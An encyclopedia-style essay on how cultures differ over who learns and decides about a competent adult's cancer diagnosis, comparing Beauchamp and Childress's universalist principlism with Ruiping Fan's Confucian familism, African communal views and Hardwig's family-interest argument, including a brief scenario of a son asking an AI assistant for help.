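# Cultural variation in norms of autonomy and paternalism

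## Who is told, who decides, and for whose good

Norms of autonomy and paternalism are a society's expectations about who gives an adult bad news, who makes the choices that follow, and how far relatives, professionals or the state may step in for her own good. These expectations differ between countries, and often between members of the same household. Doctors, philosophers and lawyers have argued about these norms longest in medicine, mostly over cancer, so much of the evidence comes from hospitals.

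In an invented case, a woman of sixty-eight enters hospital with stomach pain. She is competent, which in medical ethics means that she can understand information about her illness and weigh it in a decision. A biopsy shows cancer. The doctor tells her son first, and he asks the doctor not to tell her. He explains that she has been low since his father died, and that the word "cancer" would take away whatever fight she has left. He says he and his sister will see to the treatment, although nobody has asked her what she wants.

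Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients at five hospitals in Jiangsu, a prosperous province of eastern China, for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*. One family told the patient that he had "just a lump" and asked the doctor to say the same, because he trusted the doctor more than them. Another described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. The patients were between 20 and 63 years old, so relatives were deciding what to tell people in mid-career as well as ageing parents.

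### Three questions in one request

The son has rolled three questions together, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

The first question is who receives the information. The doctor has already partly answered it by speaking to the son in the corridor. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* (1981), a statement of principles, allows a doctor to disclose confidential information only if the patient explicitly agrees or the law expressly provides for it. By that standard, the doctor breached confidentiality before the son said anything.

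A patient can know everything and still leave others to decide whether to operate, whether to start chemotherapy, and when to stop and go home. *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life* (Searight and Gafford, 2005) reviewed research on patients in the United States and reported that Mexican-Americans who had adapted more to American culture were more likely to agree that doctors should inform patients directly, but still regarded the decision as the family's. A patient can also make the decision without being informed, at least formally. The mother could sign the form for an operation on a "lump" without knowing what the operation was for.

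Relatives can also disagree and have unequal power, so a doctor who leaves the decision to the family is in practice leaving it to a particular person. In one family that Hu and colleagues describe, the eldest uncle had the final say and opposed telling the grandmother. His youngest brother, who was paying most of the bills, agreed with him, and everyone else followed. In another, a daughter or son wanted to tell the mother slowly, but the father forbade it.

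The third question, whose idea of the good counts, is the easiest to overlook. The son thinks hope matters most for his mother. *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2025) reports an interview with a relative who had withheld the three-year death rate for a patient's illness because it "had nothing to do with her recovery". That may well be true, but the relative assumed the figure could only be useful for recovery. The patient might have wanted it so that she could settle a will, visit a brother abroad or refuse a further round of treatment.

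This question stays open even after everyone agrees on who decides. If the son has full charge, he can choose as his mother would, by his own values, or by some standard of a good old age that he thinks holds for any mother. Philosophers capture part of this difference by distinguishing weak from strong paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, while a strong paternalist would also overrule the ends. If the mother wants above all to live, and would refuse chemotherapy only because she wrongly believes it never works, the son's secrecy at least serves her own aim. But he is replacing her aim with his own if she would rather have four good months at home than a year of hospital visits.

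### The terms

Autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to decide about her own life. Respect for autonomy is the duty this places on other people. Capacity and standing usually go together, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a competent patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake that nobody has time to correct. His choice falls short of full autonomy because he has the facts wrong, but he still has the standing to refuse, and medical practice forbids doctors to strap him down and operate.

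Informed consent is the voluntary agreement of a competent person who has received and understood the relevant facts. Without it, a substantial intervention in an adult's body is ordinarily impermissible, even if her doctors recommend it and it would benefit her. Li and colleagues recount that this norm began to take hold in American clinics only in the 1970s.

Disclosure can mean telling a patient the diagnosis, which is what the illness is, or the prognosis, which is how it is likely to go. People who argue about "telling the truth" often fail to specify which they mean. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, includes both among the things a patient usually needs in order to decide. A family can disclose one and withhold the other. In the Jiangsu interviews, the children of a man with about six months to live told him that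 treatment still offered hope and asked the doctor to tell him about patients who had done well. Someone in his position could know the name of his disease without knowing that he was dying of it.

Therapeutic privilege is the practice of withholding medical information from a patient in the belief that disclosure is medically contraindicated, in the definition that the American Medical Association published as AMA (2011) in its ethics journal. Where the privilege exists it belongs to the doctor and rests on a medical judgement about harm. The son does not have it. He can only ask the doctor to use it for him, and professional bodies leave little room for that:

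- In the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), withholding without the patient's knowledge or consent is unacceptable except in an emergency in which the patient cannot make an informed decision. Doctors may still spread the news over several conversations.
- The WMA allows it exceptionally, where there is good reason to think that the information would seriously endanger the patient's life or health.
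- The GMC tells doctors not to withhold what a patient needs for a decision because someone close to her asks. It keeps a very narrow exception for serious harm, which has to mean more than that she might become upset or refuse treatment.

In the corridor, the son says he fears that his mother will be upset and stop fighting. A British doctor could not grant his request on those grounds alone.

In family-oriented consent, the relatives of a competent adult patient hear the news first, decide what the patient is told, and often give consent themselves. Li and colleagues report that in China the doctor usually approaches one relative, sometimes two or three, who speak for the rest of the family. These representatives relay the doctor's suggestions to the other relatives and, if they choose, to the patient. One doctor said he would seat the patient where she could not overhear him talking with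 the family. Patients said that when they asked questions, the doctor often changed the subject or sent them back to their relatives. Some doctors objected, typically when an uninformed patient was endangering herself by neglecting treatment.

Delegation is a competent person's decision to let someone else receive information or decide for her. To an onlooker, it can look the same as telling the family without the patient's consent. If the mother had said on admission, "If it's bad, talk to my son", the doctor could have had the same conversation with him without wronging anyone. The WMA recognises a patient's right not to be informed, if she explicitly asks, and her right to choose who should be told instead. The AMA tells doctors to honour such requests, provided they appear to reflect what the patient genuinely wants.

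That proviso matters because relatives can pressure patients. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* (2012), an article for cancer specialists, opens with the case of a 37-year-old ultra-orthodox Jewish mother of two who has advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family want all information to go to her husband, who will decide with his rabbi what she should know. When they are out of the room, she keeps telling a junior doctor that she wants to know what is happening to her. In a later variation on the case, her husband tells her that he will feel betrayed if she does not trust him to do the talking, and she cancels her meeting with the senior doctor. She may have chosen to let him speak for her out of loyalty, or she may have given in. Her doctors cannot tell which from the cancellation, and the article advises them to go back and explore it with her.

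### Paternalism, and who can practise it

Paternalism is overriding, bypassing or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Under the somewhat stricter analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without her consent, and the person responsible does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

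The son's plan does not clearly meet all three conditions. It meets the second, since the mother cannot consent to a secret she does not know about. Whether it meets the third depends on his motives. If he also wants to spare himself a terrible conversation, or to keep her from refusing a treatment because he could not bear her refusal, then her good is not his only reason. The first condition is the hardest to settle. Withholding information is a clear case of interference when the person has a *right* to it, and much of the disagreement between these cultures is about whether a mother has such a right against her own family. Two people may therefore agree on the facts of the case and still disagree about whether to call it paternalism.

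Relatives, doctors and the state can all act paternalistically. A husband hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. A doctor tells a widow that her husband died instantly when he did not. A government makes motorcyclists wear helmets. Some writers also include gentler policies, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan that they are free to leave. Others reply that a measure which leaves every option open hardly interferes with anyone's liberty. Software can be paternalistic too, for instance if its designers build it to leave out survival figures to avoid distressing the person asking. The program itself need not have beliefs about anyone's welfare, because its designers do.

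People who accept paternalism from family, doctors or the state may not accept it from the other two. A woman may be glad to have her son filter her medical news but resent the helmet law, or support compulsory pensions but never forgive a doctor who lied to her. Her son knows her and will live with the consequences, her doctor knows the disease, and the state can compel her even though its officials know neither. Traditions also differ on who should decide. Searight and Gafford contrast communities in which relatives decide with Russian medicine, where the physician often set the level of life support without involving the patient or the family. Recent Bosnian immigrants to the United States said they would prefer doctors to decide, partly to spare their families the burden. Calling all of these groups "less autonomy-minded" would hide that they trust different people.

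Much writing on such differences relies on the individualism–collectivism scale, a survey measure of how far people put their personal goals ahead of those of their family or group. Researchers use it to compare populations, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses it to score AI models' advice against data from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. A country's score averages many people's answers, so it does not show what any one person, including the mother, would want.

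### Four views of the case

Four positions on the son's request recur in the literature.

Universalists hold that respect for autonomy is a moral principle for every culture, though its application may vary. On this view, the mother's claim to be informed and to decide does not depend on where the hospital is.

Familists think some moral traditions are right to let the family decide as a unit. *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), for example, contrasts a Western principle of self-determination with an East Asian principle of family-determination and denies that the two share even an abstract core.

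On the preference-based view, the doctor should ask the mother how much she wants to know and who should decide, and then act on her answer.

On the anti-essentialist view, every culture contains rival moral traditions and dissenters, so nobody can infer a single norm from a patient's culture and apply it to her. For example, *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* notes that some Chinese scholars cite Confucian ethics to support the family's authority, while others cite it to support being truthful with the patient.

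The first and second of the four conflict directly. The last two are compatible, since a person who doubts that culture predicts what the mother wants has an obvious reason to ask her.

### The son asks an AI assistant

Suppose the doctor refuses, or agrees only if the family handles the mother's questions. The son then asks an AI assistant to rewrite the hospital letter in simple language without the word "cancer", and to suggest what he should say when his mother asks why the medicine makes her hair fall out.

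People already ask AI assistants about their relatives' illnesses. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. One in seven questions about symptoms or particular conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. About 22 per cent of the conversations came from the United States, and fewer than half were in English, so users live under very different expectations about who speaks for whom.

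AI models can produce arguments on either side of a similar case. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives examples about lying to a dying mother with dementia. One argument is that the deception would erode her dignity and trust, so it is better to tell her the truth gently. Another is that a comforting lie may be permissible because she can no longer process or use the information. The second argument depends on her dementia, so it doesn't support the son in the hospital case, whose mother is competent.

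The assistant faces the same three questions as the doctor in the corridor but is less able to answer them. The doctor can ask the mother what she wants to know, while the assistant has only what her son types. It cannot tell whether she once asked him to deal with bad news for her or has spent the evening asking the nurses why nobody will talk to her.

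## The view that respect for autonomy binds every culture

Universalists think the mother has the same claim to hear her diagnosis and make her own decisions in Nanjing as she would in Manchester. The best-known defence of their view comes from the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who sent the first edition of their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* to press in 1977. Their approach, which philosophers call principlism, builds medical ethics on four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoid causing harm), beneficence (prevent harm and do good) and justice (distribute benefits and burdens fairly).

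Beauchamp and Childress think that one very general norm of respect for autonomy underlies many different customs, and that a hospital where relatives do much of the talking can still comply with it. Critics often read them as making the stronger claim that every patient everywhere should decide alone.

### From a general norm to a hospital rule

Beauchamp and Childress start from the common morality, the set of norms that all morally committed people accept wherever they live. *A Defense of Universal Principles and Common Morality in Biomedical Ethics* (Beauchamp, 2016) gives as examples the rules against killing and causing pain, and the duties to tell the truth and to nurture the young and dependent. Beauchamp contrasts these with particular moralities, the more detailed codes of a religion, a profession or a country. The four principles are only part of the common morality, and he and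 Childress selected them because they suit medicine.

Respect for autonomy, so understood, has very little content. It includes a negative obligation not to control people's choices, by coercion or other means, and a positive obligation to help them choose by disclosing information and options, checking that they understand, and making sure they act voluntarily. In the mother's case, the negative obligation forbids her son to bully her into an operation, and the positive one requires the doctor to tell her what the operation is for. Neither obligation determines who else should be in the room or how many conversations the doctor should use to give her the news.

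The principle is also prima facie, meaning it binds unless a weightier moral consideration conflicts with it in a particular case. Beauchamp denies that he and Childress rank autonomy above their other principles. He accepts that a person's choices may have to give way when they endanger public health, could harm innocent people or would use up a scarce resource that nobody has funded. The textbook gives the example of a doctor who receives a spinal test result that suggests serious disease but is inconclusive, so she has to repeat the test. She keeps the first result from the patient to spare him distress that may prove needless, but she intends to be completely truthful about the second, well before he would have to decide about surgery. Beauchamp and Childress think she is right to wait.

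Specification turns the principle into rules people can follow by adding who must do what, when, and with which exceptions. Under the AMA's guidance on withholding information, for example, a doctor who postpones disclosure needs a definite plan for making it later. Other societies may add different details. Scholars in Hong Kong objected that Confucian ethics, unlike Western liberalism, takes for granted that children must care for their parents. In *Lessons from li*, Jecker and Chung recount Childress and Beauchamp's reply that such differences about who has which responsibilities are "certainly within the bounds" of the common morality.

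Finally, Beauchamp and Childress treat delegation as an exercise of autonomy. A patient may choose to take direction from her family, her rabbi or a tradition she regards as legitimate, and the principle of respect for autonomy protects that choice like any other. If the mother had chosen to have her son receive the news for her, a doctor who insisted on telling her everything would fail to respect her autonomy.

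With these steps the principle can allow relatives to hear the news first, speak for the patient and even decide for her, provided she wants them to. Relatives have authority without her permission only when she cannot decide for herself. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* summarises *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* as giving the family presumptive authority when patients "are not autonomous or are doubtfully autonomous", because relatives usually know the patient's values and care most about protecting her. Professionals should disqualify relatives who care little or have a conflict of interest. The mother in the invented case is competent, so her son would need her agreement.

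### A defence against Confucian objections

Some of the most persistent criticism of the principle of respect for autonomy comes from scholars of Confucian ethics. Tan and Neo note in *Re-envisioning Autonomy from a Confucian Viewpoint* that scholars have accused the principle of privileging individualism. In a 2026 commentary, Tan and Neo, both Chinese Singaporeans, defend it against the charges that it exalts the individual who decides alone and ignores decision-making by families.

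Tan and Neo reply to the objection about individualism that other considerations can outweigh the principle and that it allows delegation. The first reply does little to meet the objection, as they partly admit. In the spinal test example, the doctor delays the news, but the patient still decides alone when it comes. Delegation is the better answer, because someone who may hand the decision to her family need not choose alone. Tan and Neo concede that Beauchamp and Childress could have written more about how people exercise autonomy within their relationships.

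They apply the principle to families through specification. In Hong Kong or Singapore, a local version of the principle could make an elderly patient and her adult children jointly responsible for the decision. Tan and Neo describe Confucian family decision-making as consultation, in which no relative, not even a parent, should disregard or overrule the patient, because doing so would violate harmony (*he*) and proper conduct (*li*). They cite research from Singapore in which a family-centred process did not appear to deprive patients of their autonomy, provided that staff formally asked patients how they wanted decisions made, the patients chose the family-centred process, and they could still raise questions freely.

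Tan and Neo's account works well for families who behave as it describes, but many do not. The Chinese patients in Li and colleagues' interviews had not chosen the arrangement or kept the freedom to ask questions, and doctors often deflected the questions they did ask. Tan and Neo make the principle fit one Confucian ideal of the family, and someone who held that ideal would condemn the son in the corridor almost as firmly as a British regulator would.

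### Japan, the United States and respect for cultures

In *Common Morality, Human Rights, and Multiculturalism in Japanese and American Bioethics*, Beauchamp also questions how deep the differences go. He attacks what he calls the received view, that Eastern medicine is paternalistic and centred on the family while Western medicine is neither. He once asked Koichi Bai, a Japanese professor who had written on the subject, how to reconcile this view with the surveys he had been reading. Bai answered that the Japanese would tell him many things about themselves, "but look and see".

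Beauchamp found that doctors in his own country, the United States, had been paternalists until recently. The term "informed consent" appeared only in the 1950s. In a survey published in 1970, half of the American doctors thought it medically proper to perform a mastectomy with no consent beyond the blanket form the patient had signed on admission, and 30 per cent thought it ethically proper. The duty to obtain specific consent became widely accepted only between 1972 and 1980. If informed consent had grown out of an old American individualism, it should have appeared much earlier.

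For Japan, Beauchamp relies on surveys of doctors and patients from 1986 to 2006. Many of the Japanese doctors favoured disclosure, though a far larger share of them than of American doctors had deceived patients at a family's request. He concludes that the two countries differ in degree, not in kind. He also draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who denied that Asia has a single set of values about freedom. As Beauchamp reads Sen, many Eastern populations may put community ahead of individual autonomy more often than Western ones do, but it would not follow that they reject autonomy, because people can share a value and rank it differently.

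That distinction is sound, but it isn't enough to support the universalist view. When a son's wish conflicts with his mother's right to know, what happens to her depends on which one her doctor ranks higher. Two doctors who both value autonomy will treat her in opposite ways if one nearly always puts family harmony first.

Beauchamp's last argument is that multiculturalism itself depends on a universal moral norm. Some people hold that outsiders should respect each culture's traditions, and infer that no moral norm holds everywhere. But they think everyone has this duty of respect, including powerful majorities whose own traditions give them no reason to respect anybody else's. A duty that binds people whatever their culture is a universal norm, so multiculturalism cannot be used to prove that there are none.

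This argument seems decisive against a thoroughgoing relativist. It does not yet establish respect for *individual* autonomy, because a familist could agree that everyone must respect cultures and families while denying that a patient has claims against her own family. To extend the argument to individuals, Beauchamp points to people whose own groups mistreat them, such as women kept out of education in the name of tradition. If a minority deserves protection because a stronger party should not impose its way of life on a weaker one, the same reason seems to protect individuals within a family, and a familist has to explain why it does not.

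### A declaration that governments accepted

Universalists can also cite the *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, which UNESCO's General Conference adopted in 2005 by acclamation, without a counted vote. Article 5 requires respect for "the autonomy of persons to make decisions", so long as they take responsibility for those decisions and respect the autonomy of others. Article 6 allows doctors to prevent, diagnose or treat an illness only if the patient herself has freely agreed beforehand, on the basis of "adequate information".

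Under Article 12, people should give "due regard" to cultural diversity and pluralism, but may not invoke them to infringe human rights or the declaration's principles, or to limit the scope of either. Under Article 27, any limit on the principles should be set by law, for purposes such as public health or the protection of other people's rights. The son's request is not a law, and it is meant to protect his mother from information about herself, not to protect other people.

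Jecker and Chung criticise the declaration as fundamentally individualistic, and quote its statement that "in no case" may a community's agreement or a leader's consent replace an individual's. That statement comes from a paragraph on research involving groups, so it is weaker evidence about hospital treatment than they suggest. The general rule on treatment is also individualistic, but its wording is milder. It does not define "adequate information" or mention patients who would rather not know.

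The acclamation shows that governments were willing to endorse this wording, but it is poor evidence of what their citizens believed or what their doctors did in practice. In a statement that UN News quoted in *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005), UNESCO left it to states to write legal texts "appropriate to their cultures and tradition".

### Whether a common morality exists

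This view presupposes a common morality that includes respect for autonomy. Robert Baker, a philosopher and historian of medical ethics, argued in 1998 that no basic principles have been accepted in all cultures and periods, and that international bioethics should rest instead on what different parties can negotiate. Beauchamp's own history of American medicine supports Baker's argument. The doctors of 1970 were presumably committed to morality, yet many of them saw nothing wrong with operating on patients who had signed a blanket consent form. Beauchamp can answer that they held the general principle but had not yet specified it as informed consent. He would then need evidence that they held it, apart from how they obtained consent.

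Other critics accept that a common morality exists but say that Beauchamp and Childress have described a local one. The Danish bioethicist Søren Holm called it an American common morality and suggested that the content and strength of each principle may vary between cultures. Jecker and Chung extend the criticism to bioethics as a whole. They cite a count of 4,029 articles published in nine bioethics journals between 1990 and 2003, of which 59.3 per cent came from the United States. They also quote the philosopher Henry Rosemont, who traced the idea of human rights to a view of people as freely choosing individuals, found in Descartes, Locke and the declarations of the American and French revolutions.

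A count of journal articles cannot refute the principle, because an idea that began in one place can still be true everywhere. But it is a reason to suspect that Beauchamp and Childress mistook their own habits for everyone's. Beauchamp grants that this could happen, and says they would then have to revise their list of principles, but not their belief that some core principles are universal.

Jecker and Chung have a better objection. Childress and Beauchamp allow other norms to outweigh autonomy, but the norms they weigh against it are their other three principles, not the Confucian virtues. In practice, a son who appeals to filial duty has to restate it as a claim about preventing harm before it counts. He may feel that the restatement leaves out his point, that a good son cares for his mother in this way.

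Beauchamp distinguishes three ways to support the common morality. A philosopher can derive its norms from an ethical theory, for instance by showing that they work best at limiting conflict and suffering. She can also analyse the concept of morality and find that it includes these norms. Or researchers can investigate whether people share them. Beauchamp acknowledges that nobody has yet done the empirical research, and that even a successful study would show only that people share the norms, without justifying them.

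In *How to Deal with Counter-Examples to Common Morality Theory*, Herissone-Kelly finds a flaw in Beauchamp and Childress's plan for that research. They propose to identify morally committed people by their acceptance of nonmaleficence, and then to see what other norms those people share. This assumes that anyone who accepts one basic moral norm accepts them all, and Herissone-Kelly can find no argument for that assumption. His test case comes from R. E. Florida, who claimed that Buddhist cultures have no principle of respect for autonomy because Buddhist metaphysics denies that individuals are really separate. But non-harm, or *ahimsa*, is central to Buddhist ethics, so if Florida is right, a Buddhist can be morally committed without accepting respect for autonomy.

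A universalist might doubt Florida's claim, since Buddhists in Tibet and Myanmar have objected to coercion. Herissone-Kelly shares the doubt but asks how anyone knows that their objection comes from respect for autonomy and not from some other principle. He thinks principlists can solve this problem only by giving up the idea that principles are real things underlying people's rules. They would have to treat a principle as a way of sorting rules, correct if it is consistent with the rules and organises them efficiently. Beauchamp and Childress could then classify the Buddhists' rule against coercion under respect for autonomy, but a theorist in Myanmar who classified it under something else, and had no principle of autonomy at all, would be equally right.

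That result affects how we judge the mother's case. If the rule against coercion belongs under respect for autonomy, it is natural to extend it to secrets, since a lie can take a decision away from her just as force can. If it belongs under non-harm, a secret kept out of kindness may not break it. Two theorists could therefore agree about every case of force and still disagree about whether it is wrong to keep a secret from her.

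### What the principle still forbids

Specification may also make the principle of respect for autonomy too broad to guide doctors. If American disclosure rules, filial duties in Hong Kong and family consultation in Singapore all count as versions of it, perhaps any practice would count.

Beauchamp says that rules of informed consent may differ between institutions, but they must derive from respect for autonomy and must not violate it. Similarly, a town can specify "drive safely" as a speed limit of twenty or thirty miles an hour, but not as permission to drive at any speed.

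Suppose the doctor agrees to the son's request to hide the diagnosis from his mother, who is competent and has never delegated any decisions. Delegation cannot justify the secret, because nobody asked her. Even if her son is right that she would have left everything to him, she has not made that choice. Specification cannot justify it either, because a rule that relatives of competent patients hear the news and decide what to pass on takes decisions away from the patient instead of filling in the details of how to respect them. The doctor could then only argue that something outweighs her claim in this case. He would need a reason specific to her, such as good evidence that the news would put her in serious danger. A custom of telling families first is not such a reason, because it applies whether or not the news would endanger the patient.

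So the principle rules out family-oriented consent as the standard practice for competent adults who have not agreed to it, but it allows exceptions.

It is unclear how much room the principle leaves for withholding a diagnosis, as Tan and Neo's treatment of this case shows. They write that the principle does not always require a doctor to reveal the diagnosis, even when the patient asks, because other considerations can outweigh it. They also write that families and doctors should generally avoid excluding a patient from consent without her knowledge or permission, because doing so may harm her. The first statement allows exceptions to the second, but Tan and Neo do not say how serious a danger would justify one. The passages they take from Beauchamp and Childress concern a doctor who waits for a second test and doctors who break bad news in stages. These passages support delaying disclosure,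 but not keeping a woman ignorant of her cancer until she dies.

Their objection to excluding her also depends on harm. If patients in her position turned out not to be harmed, the objection would no longer hold, but a universalist would still think the doctor had wronged her. *Patients’ preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions*, an article about Saudi hospitals, avoids this problem by counting the exclusion itself as a harm, along with the loss of privacy and of the chance to consent.

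Holm's suggestion that the *strength* of a principle may vary between cultures is harder for universalists to answer. Beauchamp refuses to rank the principles, so he has no formula for weighing autonomy against a family's fears. In a hospital that gives autonomy little weight, doctors could find a sufficient reason for secrecy in almost every case, and the practice he has ruled out would continue as a series of exceptions. Professional bodies deal with this by setting a threshold, as the GMC does when it refuses to count mere upset as serious harm. Much of the mother's protection therefore depends on a threshold that comes from the regulator, not from the common morality.

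Deng and Fan (2025), in *Principlism language in contemporary Chinese bioethics*, reject principlism as the framework for Chinese bioethics. They agree that terminally ill patients in China should take more part in decisions, but want the change to come through Confucian virtue ethics and medical rituals. They argue that principlism's individualistic orientation clashes with Chinese clinical practice, and that adopting more of it is not the remedy. Fan had already argued in 1997 that the Western and East Asian principles are incommensurable. On that view, a Chinese family's authority over what a patient is told is not a local version of respect for autonomy and does not need to qualify as one.

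## The view that the family is the proper decision-maker

Beauchamp and Childress would let a son decide for his mother if she had authorised him. Familists, who think the family rightly decides as a unit, reject the requirement that she authorise him. The best-known familist is Ruiping Fan, a philosopher at City University of Hong Kong. In *Family-Oriented Informed Consent* (2015), a collection of essays he edited, Fan writes that from a Confucian perspective a patient has no individual right to include her relatives in the decision or to exclude them. Ryan Nash, an American contributor to the collection, thinks that asking a patient whether she would like a family decision "already does violence" to family-oriented consent. On the familist view, a hospital that waits for her permission wrongly treats her relatives as outsiders.

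### Two principles of autonomy

Fan argues against Beauchamp in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* that the West and East Asia have two different principles of autonomy. The principles differ on who has the final authority, what the decision should aim at, and which value it upholds.

Under the Western principle of self-determination, a competent patient makes the final decision, while under the East Asian principle of family-determination, the patient and her relatives decide as one unit. In the 2015 collection, Lawrence Yung compares family-determination to moving house, which most people anywhere would regard as a decision for the whole household. He says the comparison fails in some respects, because a move changes everyone's life, while a patient's brother in another city may feel only some distress at her illness, and it is her body that the surgeon will cut. *Truth Telling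 to the Patient* (Fan 2000) describes how family-determination works in a hospital, where one relative deals with the doctor so that the patient doesn't have to hear bad news from a stranger or sign a form.

The principles also assume different conceptions of the good. The Western conception is subjective, so what is good for a patient depends on her own desires and opinions, while the East Asian conception is objective, so she can be wrong about it. In Fan's example, a man refuses treatment because he judges that his life is no longer worth living, but his family disagrees. His refusal stands under the Western principle but not under the East Asian one, even if he is competent.

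In 2000 Fan used "objective" to mean the conception of a good life that the local cultural group has adopted, which is independent of the patient's wishes but not of her culture. His later work sets a stricter standard, under which even a unanimous family can be wrong. Liu (2024), who reviewed Fan's book on medicine and Confucian thought in *Family-oriented, the way of heaven, and decisions on life and death*, lists four demands on relatives. They must deliberate together, reach agreement, use practical wisdom and conform to the Way of Heaven, the moral order that Confucians try to follow.

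The Western principle of autonomy promotes independence, while the East Asian principle promotes harmonious dependence. Wenqing Zhao discusses a Chinese woman who fabricated her husband's test results to make him think his cancer was improving. The press called it a touching story of true love. Zhao thinks the wife showed courage and virtue by carrying the fear alone. A reader who values independence is more likely to think the husband lost his chance to decide how to spend his last months.

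Lisa Rasmussen, who wrote the book's epilogue, compares this case with an American one from an earlier chapter. Bill was dying of cancer and wanted to stop aggressive treatment, but he kept asking for it because he thought his wife, Mildred, could not cope with his death. Mildred knew he was dying and did not want him to suffer, yet she said nothing because the decision was his. The contributor who told their story blamed their silence on the myth of the individual. Rasmussen asks why Bill and Mildred's silence should count against individualism when the silence in the other case counts in favour of the family. Both silences may have been loving deceptions, and an honest conversation might have led to something better for both couples.

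### When a doctor may lie for the family

Fan and Li (2004), in *Truth telling in medicine*, set out to justify doctors who deceive patients. They describe Chinese medical ethics as committed to hiding the truth, and to lying when necessary, to serve the patient's best interests as the family sees them. In their account, the family judges what is best for the patient and the doctor cooperates, whereas in the older Western practice the doctor made that judgement. Nie, in *The “Cultural Differences” Argument and Its Misconceptions*, disputes that this kind of deception is an old Chinese tradition.

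The family's authority has limits. *Truth-Telling* (Yuen, 2017), a set of teaching slides for doctors in Hong Kong, summarises two conditions for withholding the truth from a patient. The doctor must find evidence that the family members care about one another, including the patient, and the family's wishes must not differ significantly from the doctor's view of the patient's medical best interest. If relatives do not care about her interests, or their decisions go against her medical interest, the doctor has a duty to tell her the truth. Fan calls the patient's claim to the truth a "fallback right", which she needs only when family virtue fails, much as spouses seldom think about property law until they separate.

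The son in the corridor would probably pass both tests. He plainly loves his mother, and he wants her to have the treatment the doctor recommends.

But Yuen also requires that the patient herself be committed to the familist approach and willing to forgo the details, because it is hard to keep information from anyone in a modern hospital. This is hard to reconcile with Fan's denial that the patient has a right to include or exclude her relatives. If the doctor has to ask her whether she is committed, the practice begins to look like the patient delegating the decision to her family. If he may presume she is committed because she is Chinese, the requirement does not protect a Chinese woman who disagrees.

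*Information Disclosure* (Pang, 1998) reports on a study of nurses working under these arrangements in seven Chinese cities. Traditional medical ethics obliges them to treat patients with sincerity, which Pang likens to a parent's protectiveness. A nurse can therefore be sincere towards a patient without telling her everything. Yuen's slides call this "protective truthfulness" and, more bluntly, "collusion". Pang's nurses were ambivalent. They also had to uphold the patient's right to information, and they faced much the same difficulties over disclosure as nurses elsewhere. This counts somewhat against Fan's view, because nurses who had only the East Asian principle to follow would have less reason to be ambivalent.

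### Arguments from Africa and the United States

Some African philosophers also deny that individual choice should come first, but their argument starts from the community. *African communal basis for autonomy and life choices* argues that the capacity to choose has no value in itself and is valuable when a person uses it, in the light of her community's values, to make choices that are good for her and for the community. The article uses suicide as its test case, arguing that a choice to die does not have worth just because it was made freely. If this is right, a signature on a consent form matters less than Western doctors suppose, and other people have a reason to take part in the decision before anyone signs. *South African traditional values and beliefs regarding informed consent* (2021) describes a similar ethic, in which collective decision-making takes precedence over individual consent,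 and warns that it may clash with consent procedures in medical research.

Fan wants to protect the family from the rest of society as well as from the doctor. Under the communal argument, however, the family would also have to answer to the community, so a son could not defend his secret just by calling it a family matter. Not everyone who shares the communal starting point wants to move authority away from the patient. The South African bioethicist Kevin Behrens, in *A critique of the principle of ‘respect for autonomy’*, finds the principle too individualistic and would replace it with "respect for persons". A doctor could adopt that wording, take a patient's relationships much more seriously, and still let her make the final decision.

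In *What About the Family?*, the American philosopher John Hardwig (1990) makes a different complaint, that the ethic of patient autonomy ignores relatives' legitimate interests, which ought to count in decisions about treatment. Kyungsuk Choi, a Korean contributor to Fan's collection, reports that Hardwig would have the family make the decision when it would dramatically affect its members' lives. On Hardwig's view, a father who wants an operation with a small chance of success cannot treat the choice as his alone if his daughter would have to give up her job to nurse him afterwards.

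In Fan's account, relatives decide for the patient's good, whereas Hardwig thinks their own interests count too. Hardwig also thinks that patients have responsibilities to their families, but this doesn't support the son in keeping his mother's illness secret from her. If she owes it to her children to consider the burden her treatment will place on them, she has to know that she is ill.

Blustein replied in *The Family in Medical Decisionmaking* (1993) that neither fairness to relatives nor the value of community justifies giving the family authority over a competent patient's treatment. Choi worries about applying Hardwig's argument in Korea. Many older Koreans gave up their schooling after the Korean War to earn money for their siblings, and some now refuse life-sustaining treatment to save money for their children. Hardwig was writing for people who, in his opinion, thought too little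 about their families, but in Korea his argument would put the most pressure on people who have already given up a great deal.

### Divided families and patients with little power

*Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* quotes Fan as saying that the good of the family is "irreducible to the good of each individual family member". Kam-Por Yu, a Hong Kong philosopher, objects in the 2015 collection that familism might then imply that a son should let his father die because the family as a whole would be better off. Fan answers that Confucian ethics has never been about maximising anyone's interests. In his view, no formula ranks the patient's good and the family's when they conflict, and relatives should be guided by virtue and by rituals such as the family meeting.

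It is unclear who speaks for a family whose members still disagree after the meeting. Fan replies that Confucian families are brought up to reach one decision on any important matter, and that others despise families who cannot. This upbringing and social pressure no doubt produce agreement, but some of it may be obedience, as perhaps in the Jiangsu family that followed its eldest uncle.

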